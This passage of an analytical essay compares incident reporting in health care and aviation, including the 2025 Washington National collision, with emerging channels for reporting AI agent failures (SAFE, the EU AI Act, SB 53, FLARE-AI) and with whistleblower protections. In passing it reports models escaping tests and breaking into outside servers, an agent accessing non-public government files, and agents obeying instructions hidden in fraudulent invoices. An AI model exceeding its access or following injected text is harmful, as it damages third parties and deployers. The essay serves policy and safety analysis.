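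### Health care collected far more reports

Hospitals took up incident reporting on a much larger scale. By the mid-2010s, the National Reporting and Learning System for England and Wales was receiving about 1.5 million reports a year, roughly three times as many as ASRS had received in its first 23 years. Around a fifth of its reports were about patient falls. The National Health Service in England has since replaced it with Learn from Patient Safety Events.

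Researchers had found little evidence by then that reporting made care safer. Carl Macrae, a patient safety specialist, offered an explanation in "The problem with incident reporting" (2016). He argued that health care had copied aviation's forms and databases but not the investigations that make them useful. In aviation, a report is a reason to investigate. Hospitals had put their effort into collecting reports and analysing them as data, and had neglected the slower work of finding out what was wrong and changing it with the staff involved.

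Macrae thought this led managers to want the wrong things. Many wanted more reports, but a hospital that keeps receiving reports of the same event is learning little from them, even though it is good at reporting. Others used the totals to judge safety or hold hospitals to account, which gives staff a reason to manipulate what they record. He wanted to narrow the criteria to serious, unusual or unexpected events, with a catch-all category for the rest, and to count common types of fall some other way. He also wanted an independent safety team to receive the reports, because staff may leave things out of reports to their own manager.

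He was also unconcerned about bias in the reports. If a safety team draws attention to a hazard, people will notice and report it more often, which ruins the statistics but gives investigators more to learn from. This is a good reason to keep voluntary reports even if they are unrepresentative, but judging whether the scheme works still requires figures from outside it.

Macrae and the railway evaluators, Ranney and colleagues, seem to disagree about how much detail reports need. Macrae thought they needed little, because an investigation would supply it, whereas Ranney and colleagues concluded that detailed reports mattered more than a large number of them. I think they differ because of what the receiver can do after getting a report.

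A hospital can usually ask the ward staff what happened, but a peer review team has only a de-identified record and cannot question the reporter. The team therefore cannot recover details that the reporter or the neutral body left out.

Williams, Cooper and Carson-Stevens replied to Macrae in *Opportunities for incident reporting*, after analysing more than 50,000 written reports from primary care. They agreed that aiming only for more reports was a mistake, but they had developed a method for learning from existing reports and saw a case for seeking reports from particular groups of staff. Macrae accepted that such methods could help identify the causes of common events and decide what to investigate. He still thought that in many places collecting reports distracted people from making improvements.

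*Learning from incidents in healthcare* (2016) likewise describes local and national systems as overwhelmed by the volume of reports, and recommends concentrating on what each provider can learn locally. This would probably help with falls on a particular ward, but it risks repeating United's 1974 mistake if the same hazard exists elsewhere. Sehgal later called the impact of health care reporting systems mixed, and listed poor-quality reports and a lack of lasting change among the obstacles. Health care, with millions of reports, therefore has weaker evidence of benefit than a railway trial with a few thousand workers, though this doesn't prove that reporting fails in hospitals.

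### The collision near Washington National

Macrae held up aviation as the example for hospitals, but aviation can also collect warnings without acting on them. In 2025, an airliner about to land at Washington National collided with an Army helicopter. The FAA already had data on thousands of close encounters there.

In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy describes the last few minutes before the collision. On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk was flying south along the Potomac on a published helicopter route. American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet from Wichita, was approaching from the south, and the controller asked its crew to switch to a different runway. He then told the helicopter crew that a jet was circling to that runway, but the word "circling" did not reach them over the radio. The instructor on the helicopter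 replied that he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, meaning his crew would take responsibility for staying clear. It was dark, and flight 5342 was one of five aircraft approaching from that direction.

About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller asked the helicopter crew again whether they could see the jet and told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter was pressing a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds as the controller spoke, which blocked the instruction. The aircraft collided about 278 feet above sea level, killing all 67 people on board.

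The controller was handling helicopters and airliners together, and had 12 aircraft on his frequency about 90 seconds before the collision. The tower had enough staff to assign the helicopters to another controller, but the supervisor had not done so. The tower's procedures and training documents did not specify when controllers should ask for relief.

The crash is relevant to incident reporting because of the close encounters that came before it. The NTSB found 15,214 events between October 2021 and December 2024 in which an airliner and a helicopter came close to each other near the airport, out of 944,179 operations. It classed 85 as serious. That is about 13 close encounters a day, and two serious ones a month.

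Any one of these encounters would have been easy to dismiss because the pilots had seen each other or passed safely anyway. Homendy explains that controllers came to expect visual separation to work because it had worked so many times before. Each uneventful encounter could therefore make the arrangement seem safer, while a count of all of them would have suggested it was less safe.

According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the FAA did not analyse the available data sufficiently or correct the problem in time. It also failed to act on recommendations from local air traffic control staff and helicopter operators, who had raised concerns about known areas of conflict. A better reporting form would not have helped much, because these warnings had already reached the organisation that controlled the rules.

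The underlying hazard was the route, which let helicopters fly directly beneath the path of landing airliners without any procedure to keep the two apart. The altitudes published for the route did not provide that separation, though some helicopter operators thought they did. The captain of Flight 514 had similarly mistaken a figure on his chart for a safe altitude. Airline pilots were no better informed, because their charts did not show the nearby helicopter routes.

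The Army took only a limited part in safety reporting systems and had no programme for monitoring flight data from helicopters near major airports. As a result, its safety staff did not know that helicopters routinely flew above the altitudes authorised for the route. More reports from Army pilots might have revealed some of this, but a pilot who doesn't realise he is too high can't report it. Flight data would have shown the problem whether or not pilots noticed it.

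One collision can't show how often the FAA ignores warnings, because when it acts in time there is no crash to investigate. The Las Vegas tower changed its practice in 1976 after two reports, but that change required only an instruction to one tower. Separating the traffic at Washington required redesigning routes used by several organisations, including the Army.

In January 2026 the NTSB approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations, ahead of a full report planned for February 17. It addressed 33 of the recommendations to the FAA and eight to the Army. They call for changes to helicopter routes, air traffic control procedures, the way both organisations manage safety, data sharing and collision avoidance equipment. The jet's collision avoidance system worked as designed, but it does not give manoeuvring instructions that close to the ground. A newer type that receives the positions other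 aircraft broadcast could have alerted the crew 59 seconds before the collision.

The NTSB, like NASA, cannot order anyone to make these changes. Most of them are up to the FAA, which had not acted on the earlier recommendations from its own controllers.

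## Where failures of AI agents can be reported today

A firm whose AI agent has nearly paid a fraudster has no obvious place to report it, whereas the controllers and helicopter operators who worried about the routes near Washington National knew whom to tell. An industry alliance has proposed an exchange that borrows from ASRS, a few laws require developers to report disasters, and developers and public databases have their own reporting forms. Most of these channels suit security researchers or cases of very serious harm, so an office agent's everyday failures tend not to be reported outside the firm.

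### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The proposal closest to ASRS is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies and other organisations, published a draft for comment on August 4, 2026. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, runs the alliance. Its *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), the alliance launched a week before the draft appeared, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face's servers.

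The Linux Foundation's reason for SAFE is that companies investigate AI failures internally and don't share what they learn. United made the same mistake in 1974. But the alliance describes its aviation model loosely. The foundation writes that ASRS analyses and responds to flight accidents, but ASRS passes accident reports to the NTSB. In Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, Nvidia's Justin Boitano says that people can use flight recorder data to investigate incidents in NASA's system, ASRS. But ASRS relies mainly on people's own accounts, and flight recorders are for accident investigation.

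SAFE would therefore ask its members for much more than NASA asks of a pilot. This makes some sense for agents, because a trace can record an agent's actions in more detail than anyone would remember. But members would also be handing over far more sensitive material than a pilot's one-page account contains.

Axios reports that the draft invites deployers, AI developers, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part. Government agencies could join as "non-controlling observers". The accounts firm with the office agent would qualify as a deployer. A clerk apparently could not report a failure under the draft if the firm had not joined or chose not to report it, whereas any pilot can report to NASA without the airline's permission.

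Members would have to report an incident if an AI system did any of the following:

- accessed or exploited someone else's system without authorisation
- breached confidential information
- kept probing a live system after the operator suspected that it had no permission to do so.

They would also report certain near misses. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says he expects these to be the most valuable reports. He gives the example of an agent that tests a boundary and fails to get through.

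The draft says that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". An operator would have to report what its agent did even if the agent had treated a real system as a simulated one. The rule is sensible given that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July 2026 that their models had attacked real organisations during tests that were supposed to be isolated.

After an incident, members would have to keep the prompts, traces and tool calls, along with the identities, permissions and credentials the agent was using. TinyFish, which makes web agents, counts nine categories of evidence, including records of human approval, in *what the evidence list actually defines*. In the invoice case, members would have to keep the fraudster's email, the tool call that prepared the payment, the permission that let the agent change bank details, and the clerk's cancellation. An analyst could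 then see what went wrong and what stopped the payment.

The deadlines are tight. Combining the accounts from Axios and Cybersecurity Dive, a member would have to:

- notify affected organisations as soon as possible
- notify customers within 72 hours of a credible exposure of their data
- send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days
- publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, if security, legal and investigative constraints allow
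- provide an update on the remedy within 90 days.

The 90-day update would fill a gap in ASRS, which leaves the recipients of its alerts to check their own corrections. The public report is harder to reconcile with confidentiality. NASA can keep an airline anonymous because there are many others, but readers may easily recognise a company from a factual account of an unusual AI failure, especially if the victim has already spoken publicly.

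SAFE would look for safeguards that fail repeatedly and recommend improvements. The Linux Foundation suggests that SAFE could also publish reusable tests, detection rules, reference configurations and machine-readable policies. For example, after several reports of hidden instructions in invoices, SAFE could publish a set of test invoices containing such instructions, and any firm could try them on its own agent before giving it access to a bank account. Such tests would improve on ASRS alerts, which pilots can only read and remember. Some of the tools already exist. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes RAMPART, a Microsoft program that turns real incidents into tests that run again whenever the software changes.

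The Linux Foundation promises independent governance, with representatives from across the AI field and no vendor or part of the industry controlling the findings. However, TinyFish notes that reports would go to the alliance, not to a separate body playing the role NASA plays in aviation. The alliance cannot fine anyone, so a reporting company has less to fear from it than an airline has from the FAA, but the company may worry more about competitors learning of its failures. The draft offers no legal safe harbour.

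CircleID's *SAFE for whom*, a commentary from a pilot's point of view, argues that public bodies such as the OECD should help shape SAFE's categories and tests and share its de-identified lessons. These bodies would have no veto and would not see confidential reports. This seems an easy way to reach firms that will never join an industry alliance, but it would not make the alliance more independent when it handles a report about one of its own members.

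### Whether SAFE is running, and who has joined

The draft does not appear to have become a working system by December 2026. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as the current request for comments. GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026), which announced on October 19 that the software company was joining the alliance, does not mention SAFE.

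Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral are members of the alliance. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported on October 9 that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were not. When asked about OpenAI's absence, Nvidia's Mark Weatherford said the Linux Foundation was still vetting hundreds of applicants, but he did not say whether OpenAI was one of them. OpenAI and Google had signed the open letter that led to the alliance, so they do not oppose everything it stands for.

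The absence of OpenAI and Anthropic from SAFE is a serious weakness. SAFE is meant to cover proprietary models as well as open ones, so a member could report a failure of an agent that runs on either company's model. But only the developer can retrain the model, and neither company has agreed to report its own incidents to SAFE or to say within 90 days what it has done about them.

### What developers must report by law

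Companies cannot opt out of reporting required by law, but the legal thresholds are high. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) distinguishes two duties in the EU's AI Act. Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report them to the EU's AI Office. A provider is the company that puts the system or model on the market.

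High-risk systems include those that help select job applicants or decide who gets credit. Under Article 73 of the act, the provider must report any incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

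The provider must report as soon as it finds a likely link between its system and the harm, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

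These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk systems. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the act, such as recruitment, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably produce few reports before those dates. Even after them, an agent that pays invoices would not normally count as high-risk.

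Since August 2, 2025, Article 55 of the act has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The act presumes systemic risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A voluntary code of practice sets the same deadlines as Article 73 and adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to another computer. That category comes closest to the agent attacks of 2026. A firm that only deploys an agent has no duty under Article 55.

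Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers who have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers death or injury resulting from loss of control over a model or from theft of or tampering with its weights. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

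Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, even if no harm results. This applies only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Of the rules in these laws, this comes closest to requiring near-miss reports. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the office, which must publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027.

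New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It closely follows California's approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that one has occurred. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to non-public files on an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI identified the breach in August, during a review of 50 petabytes of data, but told the government only on September 10, in an email to a public mailbox. California's law would probably not have required a report of the breach, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. Under SAFE's draft, a member would have had to tell the Australian government as soon as possible after discovering it.

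In The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane accepted that the company should have been much faster. He promised that it would alert affected bodies in Singapore immediately once it was confident that an incident had occurred. That condition gives OpenAI a lot of discretion over when to report, and he set no deadline. Lehane also said that some governments want a thorough analysis first while others want to know at once, and that OpenAI would support legislation on this. SAFE's draft addresses the difference with a quick notice followed by a fuller account, which seems better than making the affected organisation wait for the analysis.

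The high thresholds are partly deliberate. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), the large developers' industry body, argues that reporting rules need a clear threshold separating reportable incidents from lesser events, and that not every near miss or false alarm will meet it. Developers have an obvious interest in a high threshold, but the burden of reports on the authorities is also a concern. As a result, the reporting of near misses depends almost entirely on voluntary channels.

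MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans by NIST, the US standards agency, to update its main guide to handling computer security incidents, possibly with a separate part on malfunctions and unintended actions. NIST also intends to write guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents and to examine how organisations share and report information about AI incidents. It has not so far proposed to collect the reports itself.

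### Telling the developer

A firm that wants the model fixed can try reporting the failure to the developer. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 reporting systems, including those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each developer takes reports only about its own products. Anthropic's and Google's forms are for security vulnerabilities, while OpenAI has one form for vulnerabilities and another for safety incidents.

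Someone who reports a problem has to work out which form to use. Google, for instance, defines four kinds of prompt-based attack, but its vulnerability programme accepts reports of only three and directs reports of the fourth elsewhere. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and people outside the field, such as accounts clerks, are unlikely to be better informed.

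The forms often don't collect what the developer needs. Developers told the researchers they want to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the location, because the same model can run on a website, through a programming interface or inside another company's product. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. This is a particular problem for agents, because their behaviour also depends on the scaffolding and the system prompt. In the office agent's case, the developer could test the right model and still be unable to reproduce the payment.

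Agent failures also fit poorly into vulnerability reporting. A conventional software flaw usually gets a patch and a public identifier that other companies can look up. Krell argues that many agent failures get neither, because the fault lies in behaviour that varies between runs. A developer may be able to reduce the behaviour through training, but cannot send customers a corrected line of code.

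Companies may keep even good reports to themselves. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, although a trick that works on one model may well work on others. Someone who finds such a flaw therefore has to report it to several companies, each with its own form.

FLARE-AI is an open-source form for reporting AI flaws. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material, even as evidence, can be a crime, so the form directs those cases to the proper authorities instead. The answers to the other two questions determine what the form asks next. A reporter can fill in up to 30 fields, but only six are required.

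For the cancelled €4,800 payment, the clerk would answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, and the form would then ask about the attack. At the end, the form produces a report in a standard format that other software can read. The clerk can download it or send it to a choice of developers, security agencies and databases. If the report names a model, the software identifies the relevant recipients, so in principle the model's developer would hear about the case.

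Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including the largest developers, and several organisations have committed to connecting to FLARE-AI. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, which exposed confusing terms and missing "unknown" options. But Longpre and colleagues leave the main test, whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes, to future work. FLARE-AI also does not format reports for regulators, so a company with a legal duty to report would still have to file separately.

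### Public databases and system cards

Public databases have the widest scope. In the comparison by Longpre and colleagues, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both accept incidents and hazards involving any AI system, and each requires only seven fields. Anyone can therefore report an ordinary agent failure. The AI Incident Database also accepts anonymous reports, which only two of the other 11 systems do. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, has a form with 53 fields.

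The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor exist to make incidents public, which is a drawback for deployers. Few firms would publicly volunteer that their payment system nearly sent money to a fraudster, with enough detail for others to learn from it. The same detail would also help other fraudsters. ASRS also publishes its records, but only after removing identifying information.

Developers report some failures in system cards, which they usually publish with a new model to describe how they tested it and what risks they found. A deployer can use a system card to decide which permissions an agent should have. But the developer writes the card, and nobody outside the company can report a failure through it. A failure that a deployer discovers three months after release may appear in the next model's card, if the developer hears about it and chooses to include it.

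### How the routes compare

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, offer a useful way to compare these routes. They reviewed the literature and identified seven choices in the design of a reporting system, then studied nine systems in safety-critical industries to see when each option suits AI. Applied to the routes above, the seven choices look like this:

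| Design choice | SAFE (draft) | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Developers' forms | FLARE-AI | Public databases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning across organisations | Accountability and safety | Accountability and safety | Fixing the developer's products | Getting one report to everyone affected | Public record |
| Who reports, and to whom | Members, to the exchange | Providers and some deployers, to authorities | Frontier developers, to a state office | Users and researchers, to one developer | Anyone, to chosen recipients | Anyone, to the database |
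| Type of event | Unauthorised access, breaches, probing | Serious harm to people, rights, infrastructure, property or the environment | Catastrophic harm, loss of control, some deception | Mainly security vulnerabilities | Any flaw or incident | Varies, often any incident |
| How close to harm | Harm and certain near misses | Harm | Mostly harm | Before or after harm | Before or after harm | Before or after harm |
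| Compulsory? | For members only | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reporter's identity | Confidential | Known to the authority | Known to the state | Anthropic allows anonymity | Can stay anonymous | Some allow anonymity |
| What happens next | Analysis, recommendations, update after 90 days | Provider investigates, authority can act | State can act, and California publishes summaries | Developer decides | Each recipient decides | Publication |

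Unlike ASRS, no existing AI reporting route combines confidentiality with expert follow-up of near misses. SAFE would come closest if it went ahead, but it would serve only organisations that join and would mainly cover security incidents.

The mandatory routes also collect the events that are least useful for learning about everyday operation. Developers must report catastrophes, which should be very rare and would become public anyway. The United crew's approach in October 1974 would not have met any of the legal thresholds in the table.

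### Ordinary failures that no route really covers

In the €900 version of the fraudulent invoice, the firm loses the money. SAFE's three main categories would not cover this loss, because the agent used the firm's own mailbox and bank account and did not break into anyone else's system or leak confidential information. The earlier €4,800 near miss might qualify, depending on which near misses the final text includes. Both events fall far below the legal thresholds. The developer's security form is the best option, because an outsider planted the instructions and the developer may treat this as a vulnerability.

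Even that route is doubtful when there is no attacker. The agent might overlook a credit note and pay a supplier twice or, when asked to tidy the files, delete old supplier records that it had permission to edit. Such mistakes are probably much more typical of office work than a model escaping from a test. But they give a security team no vulnerability to fix, and the firm will probably treat each one as a nuisance, correct the accounts and add a line to the system prompt.

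The firm never learns of some failures. If the agent emails a customer the wrong payment terms, the customer might pay too early or take its business elsewhere without telling the firm. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that companies monitoring agents could be unable to see the agents' effects further downstream. The customer may notice that something is wrong without knowing that an agent wrote the email, let alone which model it ran on. FLARE-AI and the public databases would accept the customer's report, but it would contain almost nothing a developer could use.

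Laws unrelated to AI cover a few of these cases. If the agent emails customers' personal data to the wrong address, EU data protection law generally requires the firm to notify the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. But the report is about the data breach, so the regulator may learn that an employee's software sent the data to the wrong address without the developer finding out why the agent did so.

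The most worrying gap is for small failures that happen in many places. If 200 firms each lose €900 because their agents follow the same hidden instruction, the total is €180,000, but each firm sees only its own minor loss. FLARE-AI would accept all 200 reports, but it does not store them centrally, so one of the recipients would have to notice the pattern. The EU's rules on IT failures at banks handle this better by requiring a bank to consider incidents with the same root cause together when it assesses whether they are serious enough to report. That works because a bank can see all its own incidents. For agents, the common cause may be a model that hundreds of unrelated firms use, and only the developer or a shared exchange could add up the losses.

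Until such an exchange exists, the firm's most practical route may be its contract with the agent's supplier. Participants in NIST's workshop wanted stronger provisions on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. A contract could require the supplier to accept reports of ordinary failures, pass them to the model's developer and tell the firm when other customers have had the same problem. A large customer might be able to negotiate these terms, but a mid-sized firm with one office agent will usually have to accept the supplier's standard contract.

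## Why people, companies and agents report or stay silent

Anyone who knows about a failure may have good reasons not to report it. For example, a pilot may lose their licence after admitting a mistake, and a company may lose customers. Aviation addresses the pilot's risk by offering some protection in return for reports, under published terms.

### What a pilot gets for reporting

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), advisory circular AC 00-46F, sets out the terms for reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA keeps reporters' identities from the FAA, and a federal regulation cited in the circular stops the FAA from using ASRS reports to punish people, except over crimes and accidents.

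The circular also helps a pilot when the FAA learns of a violation some other way, such as from a controller. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all four of these conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules during the previous five years
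- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The FAA reasons that someone who files a report has shown a "constructive attitude" and is less likely to break the rules again. NASA describes the arrangement as an exchange in which the FAA offers immunity and the aviation community supplies reports and public support.

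The conditions limit abuse of the waiver. Because the FAA may still record a violation, a pilot who relies on the waiver once may not be able to use it again for five years. But pilots can file as many reports as they like, and a report that leads to no enforcement case does not count against them. A pilot who broke a rule on purpose gets no waiver, but filing does not make the pilot's position worse, because the report is still confidential unless it describes a crime or an accident.

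The ten-day filing limit discourages pilots from waiting to see whether anyone noticed, but doesn't entirely prevent it. AOPA's *NASA ASRS reports* explains that the waiver still applies if the FAA hears of the event before the pilot files, for instance when a controller has already told the pilot about a possible violation. That pilot has several days to file and almost no reason not to.

In its notes on the ASRS database, the FAA warns that people who have broken a regulation may file reports to minimise their culpability. It says this is becoming rarer as people gain confidence in the programme, but gives no figures. It also warns that nobody checks most reports for accuracy. I think offering leniency in exchange for reports is still worthwhile, because a slightly self-serving account of a confusing clearance is much more useful than no account.

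### A simple model of the decision

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A party reports an event when

R − B < q × F

R is the loss from reporting, including any penalty the reporter still faces, and B is the benefit. The chance that the event comes out anyway is q, and F is the loss to a party that stayed silent if it does. The left side is the net loss from reporting, and the right side is the expected loss from staying silent.

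| Situation | R | B | q | F | Net cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 10 | 2.5 | 2 | Silence |
| Immunity | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.5 | 2 | Report |
| Immunity and outside detection | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | Report |
| Outside detection only | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 5 | Report |
| Immunity, but a near miss nobody else saw | 1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Silence |

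Immunity or a higher chance of detection can each be enough to make this party report. It reports once the chance of detection exceeds 25%, or 5% if it has immunity. Radar, a monitoring program or a victim who checks their own logs could detect the incident.

The last row is the most important for learning from near misses. If nobody else is likely to find out, a promise not to punish the reporter has little effect, and the report depends on B being large or R being tiny. A form that takes five minutes instead of an hour might achieve more than a stronger legal promise. So might a reply that tells the reporter what changed, which is one reason Reynard thought the thank-you letters mattered. Warnings that nobody acts on, like those about the helicopter routes near Washington National, make B smaller for the next person.

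The model leaves out much of why people report or stay silent. Some people report from a sense of duty, which the model could only count as part of B. According to the FAA's notes, some never report because they have not heard of ASRS or do not think the event was serious. Others never noticed the event, so they made no decision about reporting it.

### Six possible reporters of one payment

In the €900 invoice case, the office agent follows a fraudster's hidden instruction and pays the wrong account. Several people and organisations could report the incident or the model weakness that allowed it, and their incentives differ greatly.

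| Possible reporter | Main cost of reporting | Main benefit | If they stay silent | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User (the clerk) | Blame for not checking | The agent gets fixed | The real supplier will soon ask for its money | Tells a manager, but nobody outside |
| Deployer (the firm) | Embarrassment and staff time | Perhaps a better model later | Outsiders are unlikely to find out | Silence |
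| Developer | Bad press, lawsuits, pressure to fix the model | Warnings from others in return | Depends on whether victims and staff speak up | Varies |
| Employee of the developer | Job, shares, legal threats | A clear conscience | Little personal cost | Silence, unless protected |
| Outside researcher | Possible breach of the developer's terms | Credit, sometimes payment | Someone else may publish first | Reports, if the terms allow it |
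| Affected third party (the supplier) | Very little | Gets paid | Stays out of pocket | Complains, perhaps without knowing that an agent was involved |

The deployer is the most worrying of these because it holds the trace and has the weakest reason to share it. A report will not recover the €900 it lost. Immunity would barely help, since no regulator was going to fine the firm. Its R is mostly the clerk's time and the firm's embarrassment, so an easier form and a useful answer from the developer would probably help more.

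Affected third parties have the easiest decision about whether to report. Cybersecurity Dive noted that Hugging Face even helped draft SAFE after OpenAI's models hacked it. But a victim that large has its own security team, while the supplier sees only an unpaid invoice and not what caused it.

An outside researcher may hesitate to report a flaw for fear that finding it broke the developer's terms of service. Many developers' terms ban "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) warns that a broad reading of such terms can deter people from looking for flaws. It recommends that developers offer good-faith researchers a safe harbour unless there is evidence that the researchers broke the company's rules for such work. This seems one of the easiest protections to justify. The researcher did not cause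 the flaw, so protecting them excuses nobody's negligence, and developers can offer the protection without a new law.

### Sharing traces without a safe harbour

SAFE would ask companies to report their own agents' failures without giving them anything like the pilot's waiver. The Linux Foundation says SAFE aims for shared learning instead of blame or enforcement, while respecting existing legal, contractual and regulatory obligations. SAFE itself would not punish members, but regulators or victims could still take action against them.

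SAFE's members would also have to keep their traces, whereas NASA destroys its original reports. In an American lawsuit, each side can generally demand relevant records from the other, and an alliance's promise of confidentiality would not normally prevent this. A victim's lawyers could then search the trace step by step for any point where a monitor raised an alarm and nobody responded.

SAFE's requirement to keep records would matter less after a serious incident, because a company that expects a lawsuit or an investigation may already have a legal duty to keep them. It would matter more for near misses, whose records a company could otherwise let its systems delete on schedule. SAFE most needs reports of near misses, but members would gain least by reporting them.

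SAFE's backers are relying on the security industry's existing habit of sharing information about threats between companies. Julien Soriano, a senior security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. This is plausible, since competing security teams do warn each other about attacks, and a team that never shares may stop hearing from the others, which means a higher B in the model.

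However, a warning about an attack usually describes what a criminal did, and the company sharing it is a victim or a bystander. If a company's own agent broke into someone else's server, the report describes something the company may be liable for. The backers' reply is therefore fairly convincing for hidden instructions in invoices, which come from an outside attacker, but much less convincing for agents that exceed their limits without any attacker. Soriano also described reactions to a draft, before any member had to hand over an embarrassing trace.

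### Employees who report their own company

When a company stays silent, its staff may be the only people who can report what happened. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

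That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained about broad confidentiality agreements and a gap in the law. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but the risks these employees feared were not yet illegal. The same gap affects many agent failures. An engineer who reports that a model often obeys text hidden in emails may not be protected, because the company may have broken no law by selling it.

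California's SB 53 partly fills the gap for large risks. Since January 2026, it has banned frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who disclose catastrophic risks. Those employees can sue (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Companies must also tell them about their rights and provide an anonymous internal reporting process (Mondaq, *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*). If an employee shows that a violation more likely than not occurred, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions.

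The rule on proof matters because an outsider can rarely tell why someone lost their job. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure had nothing to do with those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues do not claim to know who is right, but they argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case and that other staff will draw their own conclusions.

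SB 53's main weakness is who it covers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The final text covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team may therefore have no protection under these provisions, even though that engineer may be the first to see an agent misbehave with real customers. The clerk has no protection either, because the law applies only to companies that train the largest models.

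A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies who report security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety, even if the danger itself is not illegal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

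New York's attorney general has invited AI workers to file confidential complaints through a secure portal. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* advises companies to expect more complaints from insiders and to consider investigating their own practices first.

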